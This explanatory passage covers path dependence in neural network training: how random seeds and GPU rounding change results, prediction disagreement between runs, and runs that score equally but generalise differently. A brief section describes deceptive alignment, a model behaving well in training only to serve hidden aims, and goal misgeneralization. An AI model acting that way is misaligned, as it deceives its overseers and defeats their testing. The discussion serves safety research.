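# Variation between training runs as evidence on path dependence in neural networks

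## What a random seed changes, and what path dependence means

Path dependence, in machine learning, is the sensitivity of a trained network's behaviour to the details and order of its training. The most direct test is to train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random choices, and compare the results. The copies usually get nearly the same score on ordinary tests. On unfamiliar inputs, some groups of copies still behave alike, while others behave differently from one another. This difference between groups interests AI safety researchers because they want to know whether a network's goals depend on accidents of its training or whether the data and training method determine them.

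### How a network is trained

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units, loosely called neurons. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the network does with an input. Nobody writes them by hand. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

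$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_{B_t}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $g_{B_t}$ is the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a run is one complete training from the initial weights to the final weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model sees billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage on data for a particular purpose. Each stage involves its own random choices, so each has its own seed. An experimenter who varies only the fine-tuning seed starts every run from the same pretrained weights, and so tests for path dependence over a much shorter part of training than one who repeats the pretraining.

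### What the seed controls

A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic procedure, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists several places where training uses these numbers. The starting weights are drawn from a random distribution. The training examples are put in random order, and many recipes shuffle them again before each epoch. Data augmentation alters examples at random, for instance by flipping an image left to right. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage the network from memorising its examples. Fine-tuning often has fewer sources of randomness, because most of the weights already have their values. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies batch order and parameter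 initialization as two main ways the seed affects fine-tuning.

It is not obvious why shuffling should matter when every copy sees the same examples the same number of times. The reason is that the computer evaluates each gradient at the point where the weights happen to stand. Suppose the network takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. The first step has already moved the weights by the time the second gradient comes in, and to leading order they end up at

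$$\theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B, which describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. In the opposite order the last term is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$. The two results therefore differ by $\eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$, which is generally not zero. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looked for this difference in language models that had seen two data sources in opposite orders. Comparing the trained models along the direction that the formula predicts was enough to tell which model came from which order in 92% of cases across four models, against 50% for guessing. The trace faded with further training, however, so a difference in the path need not last.

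In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary pretraining, the network's actions help produce the data it learns from next, so the effects of an early chance difference can compound.

### The noise that remains when the seed is fixed

Fixing the seed can make a run exactly repeatable on an ordinary processor (CPU), but may not on a graphics chip (GPU). *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held the starting weights, data order and augmentation constant across runs. Runs on a CPU gave identical predictions. On GPUs, which do nearly all large-scale training, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished networks disagreed on a significant share of their predictions.

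Training runs with the same seed can still differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after almost every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000 again, because the format can't represent −99,999,999, and the total comes out as 0. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel threads, and for many operations the order in which it combines their results varies from run to run. In one test, Summers and Dinneen found that this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Even tiny differences can grow during training. When they changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, the finished networks varied about as much as if they had changed the seed.

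The same seed does not guarantee the same results on different machines. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware). They point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences of random numbers from one seed. Changing the number of machines that share the work can also reorder the training data.

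Engineers can remove all of this noise. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights so that an outsider can replay any single step on different hardware and check that it matches exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a much larger family of models, describes a training system that adds up gradients in a fixed order and reports very little loss of speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), however, cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for an earlier fix of the same kind. A perfectly repeatable run is still only one draw from the possible runs. Two seeds can lead to different behaviours, but the experimenter can attribute the difference to the seed, with no hardware noise mixed in.

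### Two rules that fit the same data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* of how two networks could agree on one test and differ on another. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can get every training picture right by using either shape or position alone.

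An in-distribution test uses data of the same kind as the training data, here new pictures with the same layout. The shape rule and the position rule both pass it. An out-of-distribution test uses data of a different kind, here pictures with the stars and moons in the other corners, and only the shape rule passes. The network did very well on the first test but fell to random guessing on the second, which shows that it had learned position. Both rules fit the training data, and the network's design partly explains why it learned this one. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Researchers call a built-in leaning towards some solutions over others an inductive bias.

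D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a whole training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on in-distribution data. If the pipeline responds only to that performance, which predictor it returns is arbitrary and may depend on something as incidental as the seed.

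They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgment, so the best possible predictor on that data would use it, and every run should share the flaw. If the problem is underspecification, runs with equal scores on ordinary tests should spread out on the harder ones. Training the same network repeatedly can therefore distinguish the two failures by showing whether all the copies get worse together or some do much worse than others.

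The stars and moons example shows a limit to that reasoning. Both rules fit the data equally well, but the network's inductive bias could be strong enough that every seed leads to the position rule. All the copies would then fail in the same way, as in the ink example, even though the other rule is better. Agreement between runs may therefore come from the inductive bias rather than the data.

### Path dependence and its parts

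The next question is how training arrives at a particular solution. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details and dynamics of training. Hebbar and Hubinger focus mainly on behaviour outside the training data, where the loss does not constrain it.

Hubinger drew the contrast between high and low path dependence in a talk he posted under the name evhub (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. With high path dependence, different runs can end in very different models, and predicting the result means asking what forms first and what that makes easier to learn next. With low path dependence, similar training processes arrive at essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT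 that generalised differently, and reinforcement learning, where one setup can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does poorly on new examples for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues that found gradient descent about as likely to reach a given solution as random sampling of weights that fit the data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence at the time, and said that these were not the only possibilities.

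Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence into eight properties, three of which compare finished networks. *Variance across runs* is how much the final models differ, in how they generalise and how they work internally, when only the seed changes. *Sensitivity to small changes in the setup* is how much they differ when, for example, two laboratories follow broadly the same recipe with different implementation details. *Existence of distinct clusters* is whether the models fall into a few types or spread along a continuum. As an example of clustering, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine models that each answer five related reasoning questions either all "yes" or all "no".

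Another four concern what happens during a run:

- *Stability of clusters*: a network that falls into one type early on stays in it. A small nudge to its weights wears off as training continues, while a strong enough push moves it into another type for good.
- *Predictive power of the half-trained model*: if an agent ends up with the wrong goal in half of all runs, someone who paused training early could tell which kind of run this was.
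- *Sensitivity to early interventions*: a little human feedback or a few special training examples, given early, still affect the final network.
- *Survival of circuits*: a circuit is a part of the network that carries out some identifiable piece of the computation. The circuits that form early may remain to the end, or later and more efficient ones may replace them.

The eighth, a *closed-form inductive bias*, is instead a sign of low path dependence. With one, someone could inspect two candidate solutions, for example by counting their parts, and tell which one training is more likely to reach without working through the order in which the network learned things.

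Changing the seed directly measures only the first of the eight properties, though enough runs should also reveal clusters. Measuring the others requires copies of the model saved partway through training, or deliberate changes to the training recipe. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties tend to occur together and suggest a "general factor" of path dependence, but they offer this as an unproven hypothesis.

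Hebbar and Hubinger also reduce path dependence to two questions: how well a model's properties halfway through training predict the final model (consistency over time), and how well the result of one run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings (consistency between runs). A single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that these are opposed, so that early properties are informative where runs differ and uninformative where runs agree. Hebbar and Hubinger say it is unclear to them whether this is so. Hubinger's talk allows for a case in which both kinds of consistency hold. The definitions also allow a case with neither, in which runs differ and a model's properties halfway through training don't predict how.

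The term is also used in different ways. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 forum post, calls fine-tuning path-dependent if different seeds and initializations affect performance and behaviour. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post wanted a broader definition. He described a toy network that he had trained for about 100 steps with an extra penalty on large weights and then without it. The early penalty produced a different decision boundary, which lasted at least 5,000 more steps. He argued that almost every random start could lead to one outcome while a simple nudge led to another. His opponent accepted that this was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, because the path would hardly matter in normal training. Under the broader definition, agreement among runs does not show that path dependence is absent.

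### Why it matters for learned objectives

A learned objective is the goal a trained network's behaviour pursues, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. In Hubinger's example, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. This is the stars-and-moons problem with goals instead of labels. Both goals earned the same reward in training, so only an unfamiliar level could show which one the agent had learned. Competently pursuing the wrong goal in such a level is called goal misgeneralization.

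If the choice between such goals varies from run to run, one safe run is not evidence that the next will be safe. A laboratory could test a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong with its goals, retrain it with a new seed or a minor fix, and get a model to which the test results no longer apply. Hebbar and Hubinger add that laboratories might have to copy each other's training procedures very closely to get the same result. They also see advantages in high path dependence. A goal that researchers checked halfway through training would be more likely to persist to the end, and an early correction would be more likely to last.

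Consistent runs would make testing easier, since what researchers learn about one copy would hold for the others, but the copies would also share the same flaws. Hubinger's main worry in the talk is deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own aims and behaves well during training only because this serves them. He argues that training favours such models under both high and low path dependence.

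## Prediction disagreement on ordinary test data

Two runs of the same training recipe usually get similar scores on an ordinary test, but they can make different mistakes. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time may be wrong about the same images or about entirely different ones. The simplest way to compare runs is to count the test inputs on which their answers differ.

### Three ways to compare answers

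The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. For networks $h$ and $h'$ and a random test input $X$,

$$\mathrm{Dis}(h,h') = P\big(h(X) \neq h'(X)\big)$$

Computing it takes only the two sets of answers, with no need for the correct ones.

Suppose two classifiers each get 100 of 1,000 test photographs wrong, an error rate of 10%. If they make the same mistakes on the same photographs, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on different photographs, they disagree on 200 photographs, or 20%. The disagreement rate therefore lies between zero and twice the error rate. If their mistakes are independent, the rate is near the top of that range. In a task with two classes, the networks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which would then happen on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of inputs. With more classes the rate is slightly higher, because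 both networks can be wrong in different ways.

The raw rate is awkward to compare between tasks, since accurate networks have little room to disagree. Two networks with 1% error agree on at least 98% of inputs, however different their mistakes are. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. When researchers apply it to errors, they take the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong, $p_o$, and compare it with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

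$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For two networks with 10% error, $p_e$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa is 0 if their mistakes are independent, 1 if they misclassify exactly the same photographs, and −0.11 if they never misclassify the same one. This version of kappa ignores which wrong answer a network gave, so if one network calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a frog, that counts as agreement.

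Both measures use only the final answer. A classifier normally computes a probability for every class and answers with the most probable one, so a tiny difference in the probabilities can flip the answer while a large one leaves it unchanged. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, compare the probabilities themselves. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

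$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If one network gives a photograph 51% for cat and 49% for dog, and another gives the reverse, their top answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the first gives 99% for cat and the second 51%, both answer "cat", but the divergence is 0.62. Johnson and Zhang average this divergence over inputs and over pairs of runs that share a training set, and call the result inconsistency. Comparisons of language models often use the same divergence at each token (a word or word fragment).

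### Networks disagree about as often as they are wrong

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers of the same type on separate training sets from the same source, until each classifier fitted its own set perfectly. They found that the probability of the two classifiers agreeing on a test input was roughly equal to their test accuracy. This held for neural networks, decision trees and kernel machines.

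In the example above, the two classifiers would disagree on about 10% of the photographs, which is half the maximum and well below the 18% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In a two-class task, exactly one classifier would be wrong on 100 photographs and both would be wrong on 50, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Kappa would be 0.44.

An experiment in the same paper suggests why this might happen. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to sort photographs into animals and objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. A classifier that minimized mistakes would call every cat an animal, since most cats still had that label. The trained network instead called roughly 30% of new cats objects and left the other animals largely alone, as though it drew its answers at random in the proportions of the training labels. If two networks both do this, their answers and the correct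 label are like three draws from one distribution, so any two of them should differ equally often. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the result only for a much simpler method, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example.

Their two networks had seen different data, so the disagreement could have come from the data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, removed that difference. They trained ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, on the same photographs and varied only the starting weights or only the order of the data. For comparison, they also trained pairs on training sets with no photograph in common. One set of results comes from networks trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes:

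| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training photographs | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights and training photographs | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Networks trained on the same photographs from different starting weights disagreed with each other almost nine-tenths as much as networks that differed in both their starting weights and all their training photographs. On ordinary test data, much of the variation between networks therefore does not depend on which examples they were trained on.

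The pattern also held on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Jiang and colleagues varied the network's width and depth and the training batch size, and the disagreement rate tracked the resulting small changes in test error. The match is looser when runs share their data. In the main experiments, these runs had a test error up to 30% higher than their disagreement rate, so a pair that disagreed on 10% of inputs might have an error of 10% to 13%.

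### Why the two rates match

Error and disagreement match over the test set as a whole but not on each input. On many inputs the runs disagree more often than they are wrong, on many others they are wrong more often than they disagree, and these differences cancel out. This contradicts a simple explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal considered, in which every input is either so easy that all runs get it right or so hard that every run guesses at random, because error and disagreement would then be equal on each input.

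Jiang and colleagues attributed the cancellation to calibration. An ensemble of a very large number of training runs, each voting on every input, is calibrated if the vote shares match the true frequencies. For example, of the photographs that 70% of runs call a cat, 70% should be cats.

In a two-class task, if 70% of runs label a photograph "cat" and 30% label it "dog", two runs picked at random disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. A random run is wrong 30% of the time if the photograph shows a cat and 70% of the time if it shows a dog. Calibration means that 70% of all such photographs show cats, so the average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, the same as the disagreement rate.

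The general argument is almost as short. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of runs that answer class $k$ on input $x$. Two independent runs both answer $k$ with probability $q_k(x)^2$, so the expected disagreement rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Dis}] = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k(X)^2\Big]$$

A randomly chosen run is correct when it answers with the true class $Y$, which has probability $q_Y(X)$. The expected error is therefore

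$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Err}] = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y=k\}\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{Y=k\}$ is 1 if the true class is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Calibration says that among inputs with $q_k(X) = q$, a fraction $q$ truly belong to class $k$. On average, then, the indicator can be replaced by $q_k(X)$, and the second expression becomes the same as the first.

When calibration is imperfect, the difference between the two rates can't exceed a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. This limit is loose. For the runs in the table that differed only in their starting weights, it was about 10 percentage points, and the actual gap was 3. Jiang and colleagues checked that ensembles of 100 networks were close to calibrated on these datasets, but did not prove that training must produce calibrated ensembles. They also could not fully explain why the disagreement rate of a single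 pair of networks is usually so close to the average over all pairs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the argument applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, not only to neural networks or separate training runs. A single calibrated network would also satisfy the equality if two answers were drawn at random from its probabilities for each input. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities. They add that this rate combines two kinds of uncertainty, the ambiguity of the inputs and the differences between models that fit the same data. The distinction matters for path dependence because a blurred photograph that every network puts at close to 50% cat can produce as many split votes as a clear one that only half the networks have learned to recognise.

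### Where the match breaks down

The equality fails when the ensemble is badly calibrated, and it fails worst when all the runs make the same mistake. If every copy of the skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink, they would all miss the same cancers in photographs without ink, so disagreement would be low and error high.

Nakkiran and Bansal expected their result to weaken on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues tested this with PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches covering the same seven categories. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large photograph collection, the equality held approximately except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

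This partial success raised the hope of estimating a network's error in a new setting without labels. Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular, because the equality depends on the ensemble being calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. They also found that, even on ordinary test data, ensembles are less calibrated on inputs where their members disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable where someone would most want it. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity to their paper as a caveat after seeing a draft of the critique.

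Even on data of the same kind as the training set, whether disagreement equals test error depends on how the networks were trained. The earlier experiments used networks with nearly zero training error. Johnson and Zhang tested a wider range of training lengths and learning rates, with small training sets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Disagreement was close to test error on only one of the three datasets. Practitioners often stop training on large datasets such as ImageNet well before the training error reaches zero, so these exceptions are not unusual.

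Johnson and Zhang's own measure, inconsistency, predicted the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on training data and on new data, across ten combinations of dataset, network and training method. It did so better than the usual predictors, which measure how sharply the loss rises around the final weights. Johnson and Zhang also trained pairs of networks side by side with a penalty on the divergence between their outputs. On a set of food photographs, this reduced the test error from 6.00% to 5.77%. Some of the variation between runs is therefore avoidable, and removing it can make the networks more accurate.

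They also found a source of variation that has little to do with the path as a whole. When the learning rate stayed constant to the end of training, larger rates produced more inconsistency, apparently because the last few batches kept shifting the weights. Letting the rate fall towards zero, or averaging the weights over many steps, kept this noise low. A comparison of runs that use neither method will partly measure where the weights happened to be when training stopped.

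### 60,000 runs at each training length

Jiang and colleagues' networks gave different answers but had almost the same test error. It was unclear whether the small remaining differences in error meant that some seeds produce better networks. Jordan (2023) investigated this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, using a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs. He repeated the training 60,000 times for each length, changing only the seed, and saved every network's answers to the 10,000 test photographs.

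After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Some networks made over 10% fewer mistakes than average, so their seeds appear to have given them a real advantage.

Jordan then split the test photographs into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on each half. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that score high on the first half should also score high on the second. They did after short training, but after 64 epochs the two scores were almost unrelated. The network with the best score on the first half was not above average on the second, and the top quarter of networks on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

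This is because the networks' mistakes on different photographs were almost independent. One test photograph was classified correctly by 36.2% of the 60,000 networks and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. A training run is like tossing one coin per photograph, with each coin biased by that photograph's difficulty. A seed that does best on the first half of the test set was lucky on those 5,000 photographs, and that luck barely carries over to the other half.

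Jordan's independence means that a run's unusual success on one photograph does not help predict how that run will do on the next. Two runs still share many mistakes, because some photographs are hard for every run.

If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get photograph $i$ wrong, coin-tossing predicts a variance in the test error of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

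For the 64-epoch runs this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 in the experiment. Jordan proved that the observed variance minus the predicted variance, after a tiny rescaling, estimates the variance in the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. Here the difference is 0.149² − 0.145², which gives an estimated standard deviation in true accuracy of a little over 0.03 points. After 4 epochs the same calculation gives 0.52 points, so briefly trained networks do differ in quality.

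Calibration also predicts how much test scores should vary between runs. With two classes, if a share q of runs votes for one class on a photograph, the average error on that photograph is 2q(1 − q). The variance in whether a run classifies it correctly is q(1 − q), which is half the average error. If runs' errors on different photographs are independent, the variance of the test score is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test photographs. For a classifier with 10% error and 10,000 test photographs, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, which cover every way of splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it matched the measured variation almost perfectly.

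If only half the runs had learned some useful feature, those runs would tend to be right together on all the photographs where it helps, so errors would be correlated across photographs. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test photographs, only five departed from independence by more than 2 points. This is evidence against runs falling into large, distinct groups on this data, but it is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. A pair cannot depart from independence by 2 points if it includes a photograph that nearly every run gets right, and most of the photographs are like that. The test also cannot reveal differences between runs that never affect their answers to ordinary photographs.

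Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that seeds make little difference to true accuracy, one of which was unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned the smaller and larger versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. True accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so picking the best of several seeds gives a better network for the larger model.

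The other exception was data unlike the training set. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNets on ImageNet and estimated the variation in their true accuracy on five test sets:

| Test set | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

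The last three sets deliberately differ from the training photographs, and the networks' accuracy varied several times as much on them. On sketches, any 50 runs will on average include two whose true accuracy differs by more than a point. A network's score on the ordinary validation set barely predicted its scores on the unfamiliar sets. Scores on the unfamiliar sets barely predicted one another either, except that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like pictures, were modestly correlated. So the seeds did not differ in any general ability to handle unfamiliar data. Jordan did not know why the extra variation appears, but it is small in absolute terms, a fraction of a point for networks that averaged 71% on the validation set.

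### When independent training must lead to agreement

All of these results are measurements, and none of them explains in advance when two runs should agree. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, offer a condition. They study models that predict a number, and measure disagreement by the average squared difference between two models' predictions, $D(f_1,f_2)$. Their main tool is an imaginary third model, $\bar f$, which averages the predictions of the other two. Writing MSE for a model's mean squared error, they start from the identity

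$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1) + \mathrm{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big)$$

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two models' errors on some input. The gap between their predictions is $r_1 - r_2$, and the error of their average prediction is $(r_1 + r_2)/2$. The identity follows from $(r_1-r_2)^2 = 2r_1^2 + 2r_2^2 - (r_1+r_2)^2$. If the right answer is 10 and the models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, and the average prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1. The formula gives 2(4 + 16 − 2) = 36, the square of the gap between 8 and 14.

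Two models can therefore disagree a lot only if averaging them would make the predictions much better. Anything that limits the benefit of averaging also limits the disagreement. For neural networks, Eaton and colleagues use the fact that two networks with n units each can be placed side by side, with their outputs averaged, to make one network with 2n units. The average can't be better than the best network of that size. Suppose each of the two networks has an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for its size. Then

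$$D(f_1,f_2) \le 4\big(R_n - R_{2n} + \varepsilon\big)$$

where $R_n$ is the lowest error that any network of n units can reach. If doubling the size would barely help, and training gets close to the best network of the current size, the two runs must give similar predictions.

For example, suppose the best average squared error is 0.100 at the current size and 0.098 at double the size, and each run is within 0.001 of the best for its size. The average squared difference between the two models' predictions is then at most 0.012. The typical gap is therefore at most about 0.11, compared with a typical error of about 0.32. The bound depends on how much a larger network would reduce the error, not on the error itself, so the models can agree closely even if they are inaccurate. Their weights don't have to be similar either. Eaton and colleagues prove similar bounds for regression trees and for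 two ways of combining many small models, and extend them to predictions made up of several numbers and to some other loss functions.

For real networks, the bound's weak point is its requirement that training come within $\varepsilon$ of the best network of its size. Eaton and colleagues assume this and let the search cover every way of wiring the n units. Ordinary training keeps one architecture and follows the gradient from one random start, with no guarantee of getting that close. If different seeds all lead to solutions well short of the best, the bound doesn't rule out disagreement between them.

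The theory also fits with the disagreement that Jiang and colleagues measured, because small differences in predicted numbers can flip a classifier's answer when two classes are nearly tied. Combining networks often helps, which by the identity means that they differ. When Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks without data augmentation, single networks averaged 87.5% accuracy and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%.

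The bound limits average disagreement over inputs of the kind the models were trained on. Two networks that satisfy it may still behave quite differently on inputs that are rare or absent in that distribution, because those inputs add little or nothing to the average.

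## Equal test scores, different behaviour on unfamiliar data

The scores of Jordan's ImageNet networks differed more on sketches than on ordinary photographs, but usually by only a fraction of a point. In other experiments, researchers trained many copies of a network, compared their scores on ordinary and unfamiliar test data, and found much larger differences.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data. Every run started from the same published pretrained weights and went through the training data three times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, a small layer that turns BERT's output into an answer. Hubinger's talk used such fine-tuned copies of BERT as evidence for high path dependence.

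The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training pairs came from MNLI, a standard collection.

On 9,815 new pairs of the same kind, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. There were 6,526 pairs that every run got right and 526 that every run got wrong.

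The BERT copies disagreed on 6.9% of pairs and were wrong on about 16%, so they disagreed less than half as often as they were wrong. For the image classifiers in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the ratio was about nine-tenths. Kappa, calculated on right and wrong answers, is at least 0.74 for the BERT copies, so they share a large part of their errors. By the calibration argument, disagreement matches error only if the runs' votes reflect the true odds, and the votes do not reflect them on the 526 pairs that every run got wrong. Some of those pairs have doubtful labels, and others need counting or knowledge of the world, such as the length of a forearm. The shared starting weights are another likely cause of the shared errors, since every copy begins with the same gaps in what BERT learned in pretraining.

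McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built around three shortcuts that a model could pick up from MNLI:

- *Lexical overlap*: the premise implies any sentence made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: the premise implies any unbroken string of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to imply "The actor danced".
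- *Constituent*: the premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept".

For each shortcut, HANS has one category of pairs where it gives the right answer and one where it gives the wrong answer. The only two answers are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. Where the shortcuts work, every run scored at least 93% in all three categories. The biggest differences came in the category where lexical overlap fails, which has five types of pair:

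| Type of pair | Example (the premise does not imply the hypothesis) | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
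| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Some runs classified two-thirds of the swapped pairs correctly and others none, although their ordinary test scores differed by at most 1.2 points. Across all five types, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. A general reluctance to answer "entailment" does not easily explain these differences, since every run scored at least 93% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer.

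The runs agreed on passives, but nearly all of them were wrong. They also did badly, with less variation, where the other two shortcuts fail, with accuracy between 1% and 14% for the subsequence shortcut and between 3% and 24% for the constituent shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the loss surface. They think it has many local minima, points from which every small step raises the loss, and that training is equally likely to settle in any of several that treat the unfamiliar sentences differently. To reduce the variation, they suggest using networks with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more of the grammar.

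### Artificial tasks with a known rule

MNLI consists of natural sentences, so it is hard to say exactly which rules fit it. Earlier studies used artificial tasks, where researchers knew the right rule and could keep chosen inputs out of training.

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 copies of a small network to rewrite strings of symbols. Each of 40 input symbols has its own set of output symbols, and the network must replace every input symbol with a valid group of three from that symbol's set. The training strings had 5 to 10 symbols and never used a symbol twice. The rule itself applies to strings of any length, with or without repeats. The 50 runs scored as follows:

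| Test strings | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.85% | 0.03 | 99.73% | 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 86.67% | 13.39 | 45.70% | 99.85% |
| 1–4 symbols | 64.36% | 18.61 | 32.80% | 96.35% |
| 11–15 symbols | 32.09% | 20.63 | 0.15% | 97.60% |

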